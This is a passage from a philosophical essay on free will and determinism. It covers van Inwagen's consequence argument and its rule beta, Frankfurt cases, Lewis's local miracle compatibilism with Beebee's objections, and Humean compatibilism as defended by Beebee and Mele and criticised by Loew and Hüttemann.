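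The debate needs more than the denial that laws govern, though. Someone who believes in powers, as Shoemaker and Bird do, can agree that laws merely describe what things do because of their powers. But if a person's state this morning had the power to make her order tea this afternoon, and could not have existed without doing so, it would hardly reassure her that no *law* forced her. A Humean who wants to remove this worry must also deny necessary connections between earlier states and later actions. Lewis does so, since recombination allows any state to come before any other. Loewer's Package Deal Account leaves open whether basic properties have necessary connections, so it doesn't guarantee the compatibilist that there are none.

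Quantum physics does not make the problem of free will go away either. Bohm's theory is deterministic, so if it is true of our world, the past and the laws entail every choice that anyone makes.

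## Why do deterministic laws seem to rule out free choice?

Many philosophers regard the consequence argument as the best argument that a woman who orders tea in a deterministic world was unable to order coffee. Carl Ginet published a version in 1966 and van Inwagen (1975) published another, but philosophers mostly discuss the versions in van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) quotes the book's short statement of the argument: if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and "neither is it up to us what the laws of nature are". So the consequences of these things, including our present acts, are not up to us.

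Inferring from determinism that the tea is necessary resembles a well-known fallacy. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But even if it is true, it does not follow that rain tomorrow is necessary, because only the link between the two statements is necessary. Likewise, determinism makes the link from the past and the laws to the tea necessary, but not the tea itself. Van Inwagen therefore needed a kind of necessity weaker than logical necessity, one that the past and the laws both have and that passes from them to whatever they entail.

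### The argument line by line

He uses N*p* to mean "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The sign □*p* means that *p* is logically necessary, and *p* → *q* means "if *p*, then *q*", which is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. He adopts two rules:

- Rule alpha: from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- Rule beta: from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Hardly anyone disputes alpha, the rule that nobody has a choice about logical truths. Van Inwagen supported beta with examples. For instance, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes in 2000, and nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends that year if the sun explodes, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends that year.

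Let H describe the whole state of the world at some time before there were any people. Let L be the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and let P be the truth that the woman orders tea.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H & L) → P) | Determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → P)) | Line 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(H → (L → P)) | Line 2, by alpha |
| 4 | NH | Premise: fixity of the past |
| 5 | N(L → P) | Lines 3 and 4, by beta |
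| 6 | NL | Premise: fixity of the laws |
| 7 | NP | Lines 5 and 6, by beta |

Line 2 only rearranges line 1, since "if H and L, then P" is equivalent to "if H, then if L, then P". Beta then removes H and L one at a time, leaving the conclusion that nobody has a choice about the tea. The same argument would work for any truth, so if it is sound and determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

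Some compatibilists replied that beta must be invalid. If being able to do something just means that you would do it if you tried, then lines 4 and 6 are true, because nobody who tried to change the past or the laws would succeed. But line 7 is false, because the woman would have ordered coffee if she had tried. Incompatibilists answered that beta is more plausible than any such account of ability. They had a point, since even compatibilists had abandoned the simplest accounts, such as Ayer's.

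### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to beta that does not depend on any compatibilist theory. They showed that alpha and beta together imply agglomeration, the principle that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. They then described a person who does not toss a coin but could have done so. Nobody can choose to make the coin fall heads or choose to make it fall tails. Yet this person had a choice about whether the coin falls neither way, since tossing it would have made it fall one way or the other.

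Erik Carlson later used the same case directly against beta. Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, uses it to distinguish two possible meanings of "having a choice about *p*". It could mean being able to act so that *p* *would* be false, or only so that *p* *might* be false.

| Truth | Can anyone act so that it would be false? | Can anyone act so that it might be false? |
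|---|---|---|
| The coin does not land heads | No | Yes |
| If the coin does not land heads, nobody tosses it | No | Yes |
| Nobody tosses the coin | Yes | Yes |

If having a choice about a statement means being able to act so that it would be false, nobody has a choice about the first two statements but somebody has a choice about the third, so Beta fails. If it means being able to act so that the statement might be false, somebody has a choice about all three, and the case is no longer a counterexample to Beta.

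Van Inwagen accepted that his rule was invalid and adopted the "might" reading. He now calls a truth *untouchable* if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth might be false. He was less confident in beta on this reading than he had once been in the original rule. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, removes the doubt with a proof. Suppose that *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" would both still be true whatever anyone did. If anyone performed any act they are able to perform, both statements would be true, and so would *q*, which follows from them. The proof needs only standard rules for "all" and the rule that whatever follows from things that would be true would also be true.

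Hausmann admits that the revised notion is artificial. A barber who shaves himself counts as "able to falsify" the statement that 2 + 2 = 5, because he is able to shave and the statement is false when he does. This oddity does not damage the argument, since H and L are both true.

Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield propose another repair. They keep the original N but replace beta with a rule that transfers a lack of choice only across logically necessary links: from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. The argument then takes three lines, but its premise is that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws *together*. Without agglomeration, this is a stronger claim than the two separate premises.

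Van Inwagen's repair also has a drawback, because it needs stronger premises. Anyone who can act so that a truth would be false can also act so that it might be false, so denying the "might" ability is a stronger claim. Gustafsson shows that only one of the two premises needs to be that strong. If nobody can act so that H might be false, and nobody can act so that L would be false, then, given determinism, nobody can act so that P would be false. Suppose the woman could act so that P would be false. H would still be true if she did, and since H, L and not-P cannot all be true, L would be false. But by the premise about the laws, nobody can act so that L would be false. The argument also works with the "would" premise about the past and the "might" premise about the laws.

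These results move the dispute away from logic. A compatibilist now has to reject a premise or deny that the conclusion matters.

### Responsibility without the ability to do otherwise

The argument concludes that nobody in a deterministic world can do otherwise. This threatens moral responsibility only if responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and Harry Frankfurt denied in 1969 that it does. Nahmias (2006), in *The State of the Free Will Debate*, gives an example of the kind Frankfurt used. Fred is deciding whether to vote for George Bush. Jeb, a neuroscientist, is monitoring Fred's brain and will adjust it at the first sign that Fred won't vote for Bush. Fred decides on his own to vote for Bush, so Jeb never intervenes. It seems that Fred could not have decided otherwise. Yet he also seems responsible, since everything would have happened the same way without Jeb.

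John Martin Fischer developed this idea into semicompatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility, whether or not it rules out the ability to do otherwise. A semicompatibilist can accept the consequence argument. *No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley 2025) describes a wider group, "source compatibilists", who can accept the argument and still hold that people are responsible for what they do in a deterministic world.

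Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, rejects this way out. If a cat starves and it is Henry's fault, Henry should have done something that he did not do. But if Henry had asked whether he ought to feed the cat, "yes" would have been the right answer only if he was able to feed it. Van Inwagen infers that nobody is responsible for anything unless they were able, on some occasion, to act otherwise than they did.

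Fred's story does not refute this, because Jeb takes away Fred's alternatives only once. A defender of Frankfurt could suppose that someone like Jeb watches Fred throughout his life, but then it is less obvious that Fred ever ought to have done anything else. The semicompatibilist's better option is to deny that "ought" always requires "able". Someone who denies this has little need for a theory of laws to protect responsibility. The Humean account of laws matters most to people who think freedom requires being able to do otherwise.

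### What it takes to make a proposition false

The book also contains an argument about an agent, J, who did not raise his hand at a certain time. If J could have raised it, he could have *rendered false* a proposition that H and L entail, and so could have rendered the conjunction of H and L false. Van Inwagen claims it follows that J could have rendered L false. But nobody can do that, so J could not have raised his hand.

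Fischer (1986), in *Van Inwagen on Free Will*, follows van Inwagen's attempts to define what it means to say that a person can render a proposition false. At first, van Inwagen said that a person can do this if he can arrange the objects around him in a way that is logically incompatible with the proposition's truth. He gave this up because of an example. Suppose that Nostradamus predicted that the Sphinx would last until the end of the world, that all his predictions were correct, and that President Nasser of Egypt could have destroyed the Sphinx. Then Nasser could surely have rendered it false that all Nostradamus's predictions were correct. But the definition implies that he could not have, because there are possible worlds in which Nasser destroys the Sphinx and all Nostradamus's predictions are correct, since he never made one about the Sphinx.

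Van Inwagen's remedy was to include the past in the definition. A person can render a proposition false if he can arrange things in a way that would be impossible if the proposition were true and the past were exactly as it was. On this definition, if J can render the conjunction of H and L false, it follows trivially that he can render L false, because H is already part of the past.

Fischer points out that this puts too much weight on the claim that J cannot render L false. A compatibilist might think that if J had raised his hand, the laws would have been the same and the distant past would have been slightly different. On van Inwagen's definition, she has to say that J could render L false, although she does not think he could do anything that would have made the laws different. She disagrees with van Inwagen about the past, but the definition makes it look as if they disagree about the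 laws.

Fischer suggests replacing logical incompatibility with a counterfactual. On this definition, a person can render a proposition false if he can arrange things in some way such that, if he did, the proposition would be false. This gives the right answer about Nasser, since Nostradamus would still have made his prediction. But the step from "J could render H and L false" to "J could render L false" now needs the premise that J could not have acted so that H would be false. The modal version is clearer here because it states the fixity of the past and the fixity of the laws on separate lines.

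### The two premises

Some recent compatibilists have tried to avoid both premises. List, for example, argues that futures can branch at the level of people because many physical states could realise the same psychological state. Cyr and Gilley reply that only one of those physical states is actual. If we hold it fixed along with the laws, only one future can follow, for people as well as for particles. So List must also let either the past or the laws vary, and explain why this is acceptable.

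In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), van Inwagen reduces the argument to its essentials. He considers the possible worlds that might be actual if someone did something they are able to do. He assumes that these worlds all have our laws, and that each matches the state of our world at some moment. If determinism is true, only our own world has both features, so nobody can do anything other than what they actually do. He calls both assumptions substantive metaphysical claims and holds that each is necessary if true. He defends only the assumption about the past in this paper.

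He takes the idea for that defence from Ginet, who wrote that our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past". It is hard to believe that anyone can now do anything about the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but Fischer thinks such examples support only the claim that nobody can *cause* a past event not to have happened. The argument needs the stronger claim that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the past *would have been* different. Some compatibilists accept the claim about causing but reject the stronger one.

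Fischer draws the same distinction for laws. Van Inwagen imagines a bureaucrat who tells an engineer to build a spaceship that travels faster than light. When the engineer objects that a law of nature rules this out, the bureaucrat replies that it can be done with enough hard work and cleverness. The reply is absurd, which shows that nobody can do something that would itself break a law or cause a law-breaking event. But raising a hand or ordering coffee isn't like flying faster than light. Even if some law would have been different had the woman ordered coffee, her order need not have broken it. Lewis based his reply to the consequence argument on this difference.

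According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Inwagen relied on only two assumptions about laws in 1983, that they do not depend on what scientists know and that they limit what we can do. If laws govern what happens, it is easy to understand why they seem so obviously fixed. The woman's order is one of the things they control, so it is hard to see how anything she can do could affect whether they hold.

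On the best system account, L is a summary of the whole of history, including her order. The claim that nobody has a choice about L is therefore partly about the events that people seem to choose. It might still be true, but it needs an argument. Gustafsson says that a Humean has little reason to accept the "might" version of the premise, citing papers from 1988 and 1990 in which Kadri Vihvelin made a related point. He also gives a quick argument of his own. You are able to do what you actually do, and just after you have done it, it is still contingent which laws the rest of history will make true. So you are able to do something such that L might be false.

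This blocks van Inwagen's repaired argument, but it concerns what the woman actually does, so it gives her no alternative to tea. A Humean who accepts Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals also cannot use it. On that theory, if she orders tea and L is true, then L would be true if she ordered tea, and it is false that L might not be true if she did. Gustafsson thinks the "would" version is much harder for a Humean to reject, because rejecting it means saying that somebody could have acted so that an actual law would have been false.

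Nahmias clarifies the role of laws by comparing determinism with fatalism. Let T be a description of the distant past that includes every truth about later times, such as how Ann will vote in 2008. T entails that she votes as she does, so if nobody has a choice about T, nobody has a choice about her vote. Most people would say that Ann does have a choice about T, since part of T is true only because of what she does in 2008. Nahmias argues that determinism is a threat only on a more robust conception of laws than the consequence argument supplies. In his three-line version of the argument, the laws are treated as facts already settled in the distant past. But for a Humean, the laws resemble T, since their truth also depends on what happens later.

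Unlike Ann, who can vote differently, the engineer cannot build a spaceship that travels faster than light, even if the law that nothing does so is only a summary of what happens. Laws therefore limit what people can do on a Humean view too. A Humean who says that the woman could have ordered coffee has to explain why she has this ability in a deterministic world when the engineer can't build the spaceship.

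## Did Lewis show that we could have acted otherwise?

Lewis answered the consequence argument in his 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". His example was putting his hand down on his desk, which he claimed was both free and predetermined. The distant past (H) and the laws (L) together imply that he put his hand down. Yet Lewis said he was able to raise it, because being determined in this way does not count as inability. He did not believe that our world is deterministic, and defended the claim that an act can be both free and predetermined only to show that it could be true.

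H, L and "Lewis raised his hand" cannot all be true, so if he had raised it, either H or L would have been false. Lewis says L would have been. On his theory of counterfactuals, the closest world in which he raises his hand departs from ours just before the act, through a divergence miracle such as a few extra neurons firing. So Lewis has to say that he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, an actual law would have been false. This sounds like a claim to supernatural power, and Lewis spends most of the paper explaining why it isn't one.

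### Stones, windows and promises

Lewis accepts the *Weak Thesis*, that he is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would be broken. He denies the *Strong Thesis*, that he is able to break a law.

Lewis explains the difference with stones. If he is able to throw a stone through a window, he is able to break the window, because his throw would cause it to break. If he has promised not to throw the stone, he is also able to break his promise, though here the throw itself would be the breach rather than its cause. So a person breaks something only if their act either causes the breakage or is the breakage. If Lewis threw a stone so hard that it flew faster than light, his act would cause a law-breaking event, and if his hand moved faster than light during the throw, his act would itself be one. He agrees that nobody can do either.

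Raising a hand is different, because the law-breaking event would come before the hand went up. Beebee (2003) explains why in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*. She supposes that she actually stays at her desk, five minutes' walk from the pub, and compares two worlds in which she is at the pub ten minutes from now. In the first, she vanishes from her chair at the last instant and reappears in the doorway. In the second, she suddenly wants a beer after five minutes and walks there. The first world matches ours for longer, but enormous numbers of molecules have to jump from one place to another. The second is closer to ours because only a few neurons have to misfire. Similarly, an arm that leapt off the desk would take a bigger miracle than a slightly earlier change in Lewis's brain.

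After the neurons fire, everything obeys our laws, including the movement of his arm. So raising his hand would be neither the miracle nor its cause, since the miracle happens earlier. Lewis wrote that "if anything, the causation would have been the other way around".

### Two ways to render a law false

Lewis used this distinction to find an ambiguity in van Inwagen's argument about J, who did not raise his hand. It is in the words "could have rendered false", which occur in both premises that head the columns below. Lewis says that an event *falsifies* a proposition if the proposition has to be false whenever the event occurs. "J could have rendered it false" can then mean two things.

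| Sense | If J could have rendered "H and L" false, he could have rendered L false | J could not have rendered L false |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: J could have done something such that, if he had, something would have falsified the proposition | True | False |
| Strong: J could have done something such that, if he had, his act or one of its effects would have falsified the proposition | False | True |

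If J had raised his hand, H would still have been true, so L would have been false. In the weak sense, then, the premise linking the conjunction to L is true, but the premise that J could not have rendered L false fails if he was able to raise his hand. In the strong sense, raising his hand would have falsified the conjunction, because H and L together entail that he does not raise it. But it would not have falsified L, since people with a different past can raise their hands without violating any law. So the linking premise fails in the strong sense, and neither sense makes both premises true.

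This does not prove that J was able to raise his hand. The "False" in the weak row assumes that he was, which incompatibilists deny. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, note that Lewis assumed in 1981 that deterministic agents can sometimes do otherwise. He showed that the consequence argument gives us no reason to give up this assumption, because examples like the engineer's spaceship only support the strong reading. *Local-Miracle Compatibilism* (2021), however, finds that such a reply answers only some versions of the argument.

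Vihvelin (2023), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and the Possibility of Time Travel*, thinks Lewis got the most important thing right when he, like Fischer, distinguished causing a difference to the past or the laws from acting in such a way that they would have been different. Vihvelin blames Lewis's wording for much of the resistance to his reply. "Break" is a causal verb, so a "weak" ability to break laws sounds like an ability to break some law or other without being able to choose which.

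### Elijah in Babylon

In *Freedom to break the laws*, van Inwagen (2004) replied that Lewis still gives ordinary people the power to perform miracles. Suppose the prophet Elijah is in Jerusalem now and in Babylon ten minutes from now. His being in Babylon does not falsify, in Lewis's sense, any law, because people can get there lawfully, but it would plainly be a miracle. Van Inwagen therefore defines a miracle as an event inconsistent with the laws together with the whole truth about the past. If determinism is true and Lewis's hand stays on the desk, raising it would have been a miracle by this definition.

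*Are we free to work miracles?* (2023) argues that van Inwagen's definition of a miracle is too broad. If Jesus rose from the dead, contrary to the laws of nature, then the whole truth about the past has been inconsistent with the laws ever since. Every later event would therefore count as a miracle, including the decoration of Easter eggs. The definition does not distinguish between an event that departs from the laws and its lawful effects, and on Lewis's account the raised hand would be one of these effects.

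The Elijah example still shows that Lewis's definition is too narrow. Beebee repairs it by saying that an event breaks our laws if it is incompatible with them *in the circumstances in which it occurs*. On this definition, Elijah's sudden arrival and her own appearance in the doorway of the pub break our laws, but a walk to the pub or a hand that goes up after the neurons have fired does not.

Graham (2017), in *Thinking about Free Will*, is willing to let van Inwagen call Lewis's weak ability an ability to perform a miracle, since the phrase then has an unusual meaning and we have no firm intuition that people lack such an ability. In his example, Alice has no desire to press a button and doesn't press it. She says that she was able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to. So she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the recent past would have been slightly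 different. Yet nobody thinks she can change the past. Van Inwagen would deny that she was able to press the button, but that seems hard to accept, since we rarely think people lose an ability whenever they don't feel like using it.

### How late is too late?

Michael Huemer defended the consequence argument in 2000 by arguing that Lewis cannot raise his hand now if doing so requires something to have happened five seconds ago that did not happen. He compared Lewis to a doctor whose heart attack patient can be revived only if resuscitation starts within three minutes. If four minutes have passed and nobody has started, the doctor cannot save the patient.

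In *Reply to Huemer on the Consequence Argument*, Beebee (2002) agrees about the doctor but denies that Lewis has to disagree. Suppose that only two minutes have passed. If determinism is true and the doctor will not revive the patient, then reviving him would require a miracle before the revival. But that miracle could still occur between now and the revival. Lewis can say that we are able to do things that require a miracle before the act, without saying that we are able to do things that require one before *now*. Beebee says that at twelve she was probably able to become a surgeon by thirty, but by twenty-five she no longer was. She adds that Huemer defends the fixity of the past, whereas Lewis rejects the fixity of the laws.

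On this reply, if the smallest miracle that could get Lewis's hand up by noon would happen half a second earlier, he loses the ability to raise it in time half a second before noon. Anyone who thinks that freedom must last until the moment of action will find this unsatisfying. Still, we lose other abilities this way. For example, someone who has started a throw can't always stop it.

### A bid at an auction

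Beebee (2003) raises a more serious objection. She imagines that she is at an auction, has to decide quickly whether to bid for a house, and decides not to raise her hand. Lewis would say that she was able to raise it, since if she had, a miracle would have occurred just beforehand and would not have been an act of hers. Beebee replies that the miracle might have been her *decision* to raise her hand. In that case, if she was able to decide to bid, she was able to do something that would itself have been a law-breaking event, and the Strong Thesis is true of her.

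Lewis argued that his raising his hand could not be the miracle, because it did not actually happen and so could not begin until history had already diverged from its actual course. Beebee replies that if this argument showed that a decision could not be the miracle, it would show the same of every event that might start a divergence, so each miracle would need an earlier one, without end. Lewis also said that no particular miracle would definitely have occurred, because history might have diverged in many ways. But he admitted that in a world of discrete processes, one way might clearly require a smaller miracle than the others. Beebee thinks that in such a world the smallest miracle could be a decision.

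The objection is weaker for brains like ours. A decision presumably involves many neurons, so the smallest departure that leads to one would probably be a small part of its beginning. But Beebee thinks it is part of the concept of a law that nobody can break one. If so, Lewis needs it to be true that no possible agent can break a law, not just that people like us never do.

Beebee considers Michael Smith's suggestion that a person is able to do something only if worlds where she does it are similar enough to ours. Worlds where a stone flies faster than light seem too distant from ours to qualify. But if the decision to bid is the miracle, the closest world where she bids is also the closest world where she breaks a law, and it is as close as any Lewis needs. Distance is also a doubtful guide to ability, because making one electron move slightly faster than light might take only a tiny miracle,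 yet nobody can do that.

A compatibilist must either give up the ability to do otherwise or accept that deterministic agents can perform law-breaking acts. The second option is less absurd than it sounds if the act is an ordinary decision. But someone who accepts it can no longer use the claim that nobody can break a law to explain why nobody can throw a stone faster than light.

Several papers defend Lewis. *A defense of local miracle compatibilism* rejects one answer to Beebee's objection and offers another. *The Explanatory Power of Local Miracle Compatibilism* answers Carl Ginet's complaint that the ban on law-breaking acts does not always explain why we are unable to do otherwise. It argues that the ban is meant to show that compatibilists are not committed to outlandish powers, so it need not explain every inability. *Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited* defends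 Lewis against van Inwagen but agrees that his view of laws cannot rule out an ability to perform miracles. It recommends adding a broadly conditional account of ability.

### Locked doors and robust obstacles

Looper (2021), in *What Freedom in a Deterministic World Must Be*, argues that nobody in a deterministic world has the ability to do otherwise without also having the *ability* to break a law or alter the distant past. Looper thinks this holds even if someone who did otherwise would do neither, and that Lewis was therefore wrong to focus on what would happen if we did otherwise.

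Suppose a prisoner is in a locked room, and if he were in the garden a minute from now, a guard would have unlocked the door first. The prisoner would not have broken the lock by walking out. But the guard is not going to unlock the door, so the prisoner can get out only if he can open it himself. The incompatibilist thinks Lewis is in the same position at his desk, with the laws of nature in place of the lock.

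To answer this, Lewis needs an account of ability on which the two cases differ. He sketched one shortly before his death, in notes published as *Outline of "Nihil Obstat"* (Lewis 2020). On this account, a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to her doing it. An obstacle is a "robust preventer", something that would cause her not to do it and would still be there if things were slightly different. Shackles, paralysis, phobias and lack of money are obstacles, but bad luck is not. The Australian footballer Matthew Lloyd kicked 109 goals in a season and narrowly missed 60 times. Lewis thinks he was still able to score each time he missed, even if minute details had predetermined the miss.

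The locked door is a robust obstacle, but whatever kept Lewis's hand on the desk was presumably fragile. A few neurons could have made the difference, so the fact that he was predetermined to leave it there was not an obstacle to moving it. On this view, the small size of the divergence miracle matters to ability, which it did not in the 1981 paper. Ability also becomes a matter of degree, and Lewis accepts that it is sometimes indeterminate how delicate the balance has to be.

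The account is harder to apply when the preventer is a preference. Lewis says that he is able to order lager although he prefers bitter, unless the preference is overwhelming. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle imagine Helen, who loves bitter and dislikes lager, at a bar where the bitter is about to run out. If it had run out a moment earlier, she would have ordered lager rather than go without a drink. Her preference is overwhelming, yet a small change in circumstances would have led her to order lager, so a strong preference need not be a robust one.

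The outline also contains a "simple proof of compatibilism". Lewis argues that we know we often have a choice but don't know whether determinism is true, so having a choice must be compatible with determinism. An incompatibilist can reply that our ignorance doesn't show this, just as not knowing whether a mathematical conjecture is true doesn't show that it could be either true or false. Lewis calls such precedents irrelevant but doesn't explain why.

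### Does the reply depend on Humean laws?

Loew and Hüttemann call Lewis a Humean and a compatibilist, but not a "Humean compatibilist", because he defends the ability to act so that a law would have been false by appealing to counterfactuals rather than to what laws are. Lewis's 1981 argument supports their reading. Its two theses don't mention the best system account, and neither does its distinction between causing a violation and acting after one. Someone who believes, like Armstrong, that laws govern and could have been different can accept that there is a world where the neurons fire, and that it is the closest world where Lewis raises his hand.

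Vihvelin's defence shows that the central distinction does not depend on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. She rejects that theory because of Michael Tooley's case of two time machines. If started, the machine on Earth would travel a year forward to Mars, drain the fuel from the machine there and flip its switch. The machine on Mars would travel a year back and do the same to the machine on Earth. Neither ever starts. It seems that if the Earth machine had started, the Mars machine would have had no fuel, and that if the Mars machine had started, the Earth machine would have had none. But whichever machine starts, both switches are flipped, so a single ranking of worlds by similarity has to make one of these statements false. Vihvelin prefers a theory that keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. With it, she can still say that we do not cause the differences that our acts would require.

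Lewis also seems to have needed more of his Humeanism than he mentioned. His divergence worlds depend on recombination, and therefore on his ban on necessary connections, which Shoemaker and Bird reject. This ban is a different part of his Humeanism from the best system account.

Beebee thinks the account of laws matters too. If laws are only regularities, it is not a serious problem that raising a hand would have required a different law. If laws constrain what happens, they constrain neurons as much as hands, and it is hard to see why Lewis would be able to do something that requires a law to be violated. She concludes that the Weak Thesis is plausible only on a Humean view, while denying the Strong Thesis is plausible only on a governing view.

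Loew and Hüttemann are right about the structure of the argument, and Beebee's point is about how plausible its premises are. Someone who believes in governing laws can accept that Lewis found a gap in the consequence argument and still think that the laws keep us from acting otherwise, as a locked door keeps us from leaving a room. The Humean can reject this comparison because, on her view, nothing forces the neurons to behave as they actually do. Even so, Lewis's reply leaves out the most distinctive feature of Humean laws, that they depend on what people do, because in the world where he raises his hand, the stray neurons make L false and the act itself conforms to L.

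## If laws only describe what happens, are they up to us?

*Humean Compatibilism* (Beebee and Mele 2002) bases a reply to the consequence argument on a point Lewis left out, that laws depend on what people do. Beebee and Mele argue that if laws are regularities of some select kind, there is a sense in which the laws are up to us. The premise that the laws are fixed, meaning that their truth is not up to us, would then be false. They call their position Humean compatibilism, the view that if laws are Humean, free will is compatible with determinism because of what such laws are.

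### Sam, Pat and Fred

Beebee and Mele begin with a story in which the world has just ended. Sam, a cosmic scribe, has written down everything that ever happened, and Pat, an expert on patterns, is looking for true generalisations in Sam's list. She finds that a description of the early universe and some of these generalisations together entail every later item on the list. Pat is a Humean, so she concludes that these generalisations were the laws and that the world was deterministic. She then wonders whether Fred, who ate toast one morning after being undecided the day before, could have skipped breakfast.

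Pat could discover the laws only once the world had ended, because until then nothing on Sam's list guaranteed what they would be. She could make a good guess, but she knew from studying lists that Sam had made up for her that a list could begin exactly like the real one and then go on to have different laws, or no deterministic laws at all. If laws were Armstrong's relations of necessity, she would not have had to wait. Sam would have recorded that being F necessitates being G along with everything else, and Pat could then have inferred that later Fs would be Gs too.

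Beebee and Mele argue that Pat's world can be deterministic even if later events settle what the laws are, because "determine" has two meanings. Later events determine the laws by making them true. The laws and the past determine later events by entailing them, and determinism claims only this entailment.

Beebee and Mele give two arguments that Fred could have skipped breakfast. One compares laws with ordinary facts about the future. Suppose it is already true this evening that Fred will eat toast for breakfast tomorrow. This is logically incompatible with his skipping breakfast, but few people would conclude that he is unable to skip it. Now suppose that the past and the laws entail that he will eat toast. If the laws are Humean, they partly describe the future, so the claim that the past and the laws entail this already presupposes that he will eat toast. If the plain fact that he will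 eat it doesn't make him unable to skip breakfast, Beebee and Mele see no reason why a summary that includes this fact should.

Their other argument is about which possible worlds show what Fred is able to do. Van Inwagen considers only worlds that share our past *and* our laws, and if determinism is true, Fred eats toast in all of them. Beebee and Mele also hold the past fixed but think a Humean has no reason to hold the laws fixed. The evening before, Pat may see that Fred will eat toast if the regularities continue. But he skips breakfast in some possible worlds with exactly the same history up to that evening, and nothing that has happened so far guarantees that Pat's world is not one of them. They say it would be peculiar if she had to wait for the end of the world and work out the laws before deciding whether Fred had been able to skip breakfast.

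Beebee and Mele then reverse the consequence argument. Fred was able to skip breakfast, and the distant past was not up to him, so the laws were up to him. They admit that this may sound strange. They mean that he could have eaten cake, and that if he had, the laws would have been slightly different. He could not have broken a law, because a generalisation with an exception is not a law. They also accept that Fred was able to do something physically impossible, if an event is physically possible only when it is consistent with the laws and everything that happened before it. They think this stops sounding bad once we remember that the laws in this definition depend on the whole history of the world, including Fred's breakfast and everything after it.

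Lewis had said that being predetermined to leave his hand on the desk did not make him unable to raise it. Beebee and Mele agree, but point out that this does not follow from his theory of counterfactuals, and they offer the Humean account of laws to support it. They also hold more of the past fixed than Lewis does, using worlds that match ours right up to the moment of choice, while his closest worlds depart from ours slightly before the act. Armstrong could not accept such alternatives, because on his view the necessitation that makes something a law is already part of the past, so any world with the same whole past has the same laws.

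They add that a Humean might also be a fatalist, who thinks that nothing about the future is up to anyone. She should then accept that the laws are not up to us either, since the laws depend on the future. So unless our actions are up to us, the fact that laws depend on them doesn't show that the laws are up to us.

### Swartz, Vihvelin and Perry

Others made similar points before Beebee and Mele, who cite Norman Swartz's 1985 claim that many physical laws "derive their truth from our choosing and doing certain things". Swartz thought that other laws were outside our control, but Beebee and Mele note that he did not show how a Humean could draw this distinction. In 1990 Vihvelin observed that nothing in an unfinished Humean world guarantees what its laws will be, and connected this with the arguments for incompatibilism. She also urged compatibilists to claim the freedom that incompatibilists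 deny, rather than a weaker substitute.

In 2004, John Perry distinguished strong and weak accounts of both laws and ability, and argued that compatibilism is tenable if either account is weak. McClure's *Compatibilism* (2011) reports his explanation of the difference. On the weak theory of laws, which Perry traces to Hume, there is a law because glasses fall, rather than glasses falling because a law requires it, and each newly dropped glass could refute the law. On the weak theory of ability, what a person can do is a matter of their repertoire of actions. Someone with healthy arms can jam a pen up his nose, though he certainly won't, while someone who cannot move his arms can't.

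Perry thinks the weak theory of laws would solve the problem of free will, but he rejects it because he believes we can see causation. He relies on the weak theory of ability instead. A Humean may need something like it too, since denying that laws govern does not explain what it takes to be able to skip breakfast.

Contrary to McClure's report, the weak theory of laws doesn't imply that statements about the future are neither true nor false until the events happen. In Pat's world it could have been true all along that Fred would eat toast, and the laws could still have depended on his eating it. Whether the future is unsettled in this way is a question about time, and Humeans disagree about it.

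### The cancelled flight

Loew and Hüttemann think that Humean compatibilism is right but that neither of Beebee and Mele's arguments establishes it. They also object that the strategy is indirect, since it starts with Fred's ability and concludes that the claim that the laws are fixed must be false, without saying what is wrong with that claim.

Loew and Hüttemann object to the comparison with future facts with another story about Fred, based on a type of case they learned from Vihvelin. Fred is in a taxi to the airport and will reach his conference on time only if his flight leaves as scheduled. Nothing has yet determined whether it will leave, but in fact the airline will cancel it, and Fred can do nothing about that. Loew and Hüttemann conclude that this fact about the future already makes him unable to arrive on time. The fact that he will eat toast leaves him able to skip breakfast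 only because that fact depends on what he decides. So Beebee and Mele need to show that laws also depend on what we decide.

A defender might answer that Fred's trouble comes from his lack of control over the airline, not from the future cancellation. But then control still matters most, and we can't settle whether we have it just by noting that laws are partly about the future. If a law concerned only distant stars, its truth would depend on future events that nobody could affect.

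Loew and Hüttemann have a different objection to the argument about Pat having to wait. Humeans already accept that later events help settle many facts about the present. For Lewis, whether one event causes another depends on counterfactuals, which depend on the laws, which depend on all of history. Whether a vase is breakable depends partly on the future for the same reason. In the rows of cells, too, whether cell 2 could have been dark depended on what happened after cell 12. A Humean who accepts all this can hardly find it peculiar that Fred's abilities also depend on the future.

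This objection is sound but limited. Beebee and Mele could reply that abilities are special because people have to decide what to do before the future happens, but they would then have to explain why that matters for abilities and not for the causes and dispositions that people also rely on when they decide.

### Three raised hands

Loew and Hüttemann themselves argue directly against the fixity of the laws. They use the notion of *grounding*, where one fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. Humeans think the mosaic grounds the laws. Like van Inwagen, Loew and Hüttemann say that something is up to a person if she can render the corresponding proposition false.

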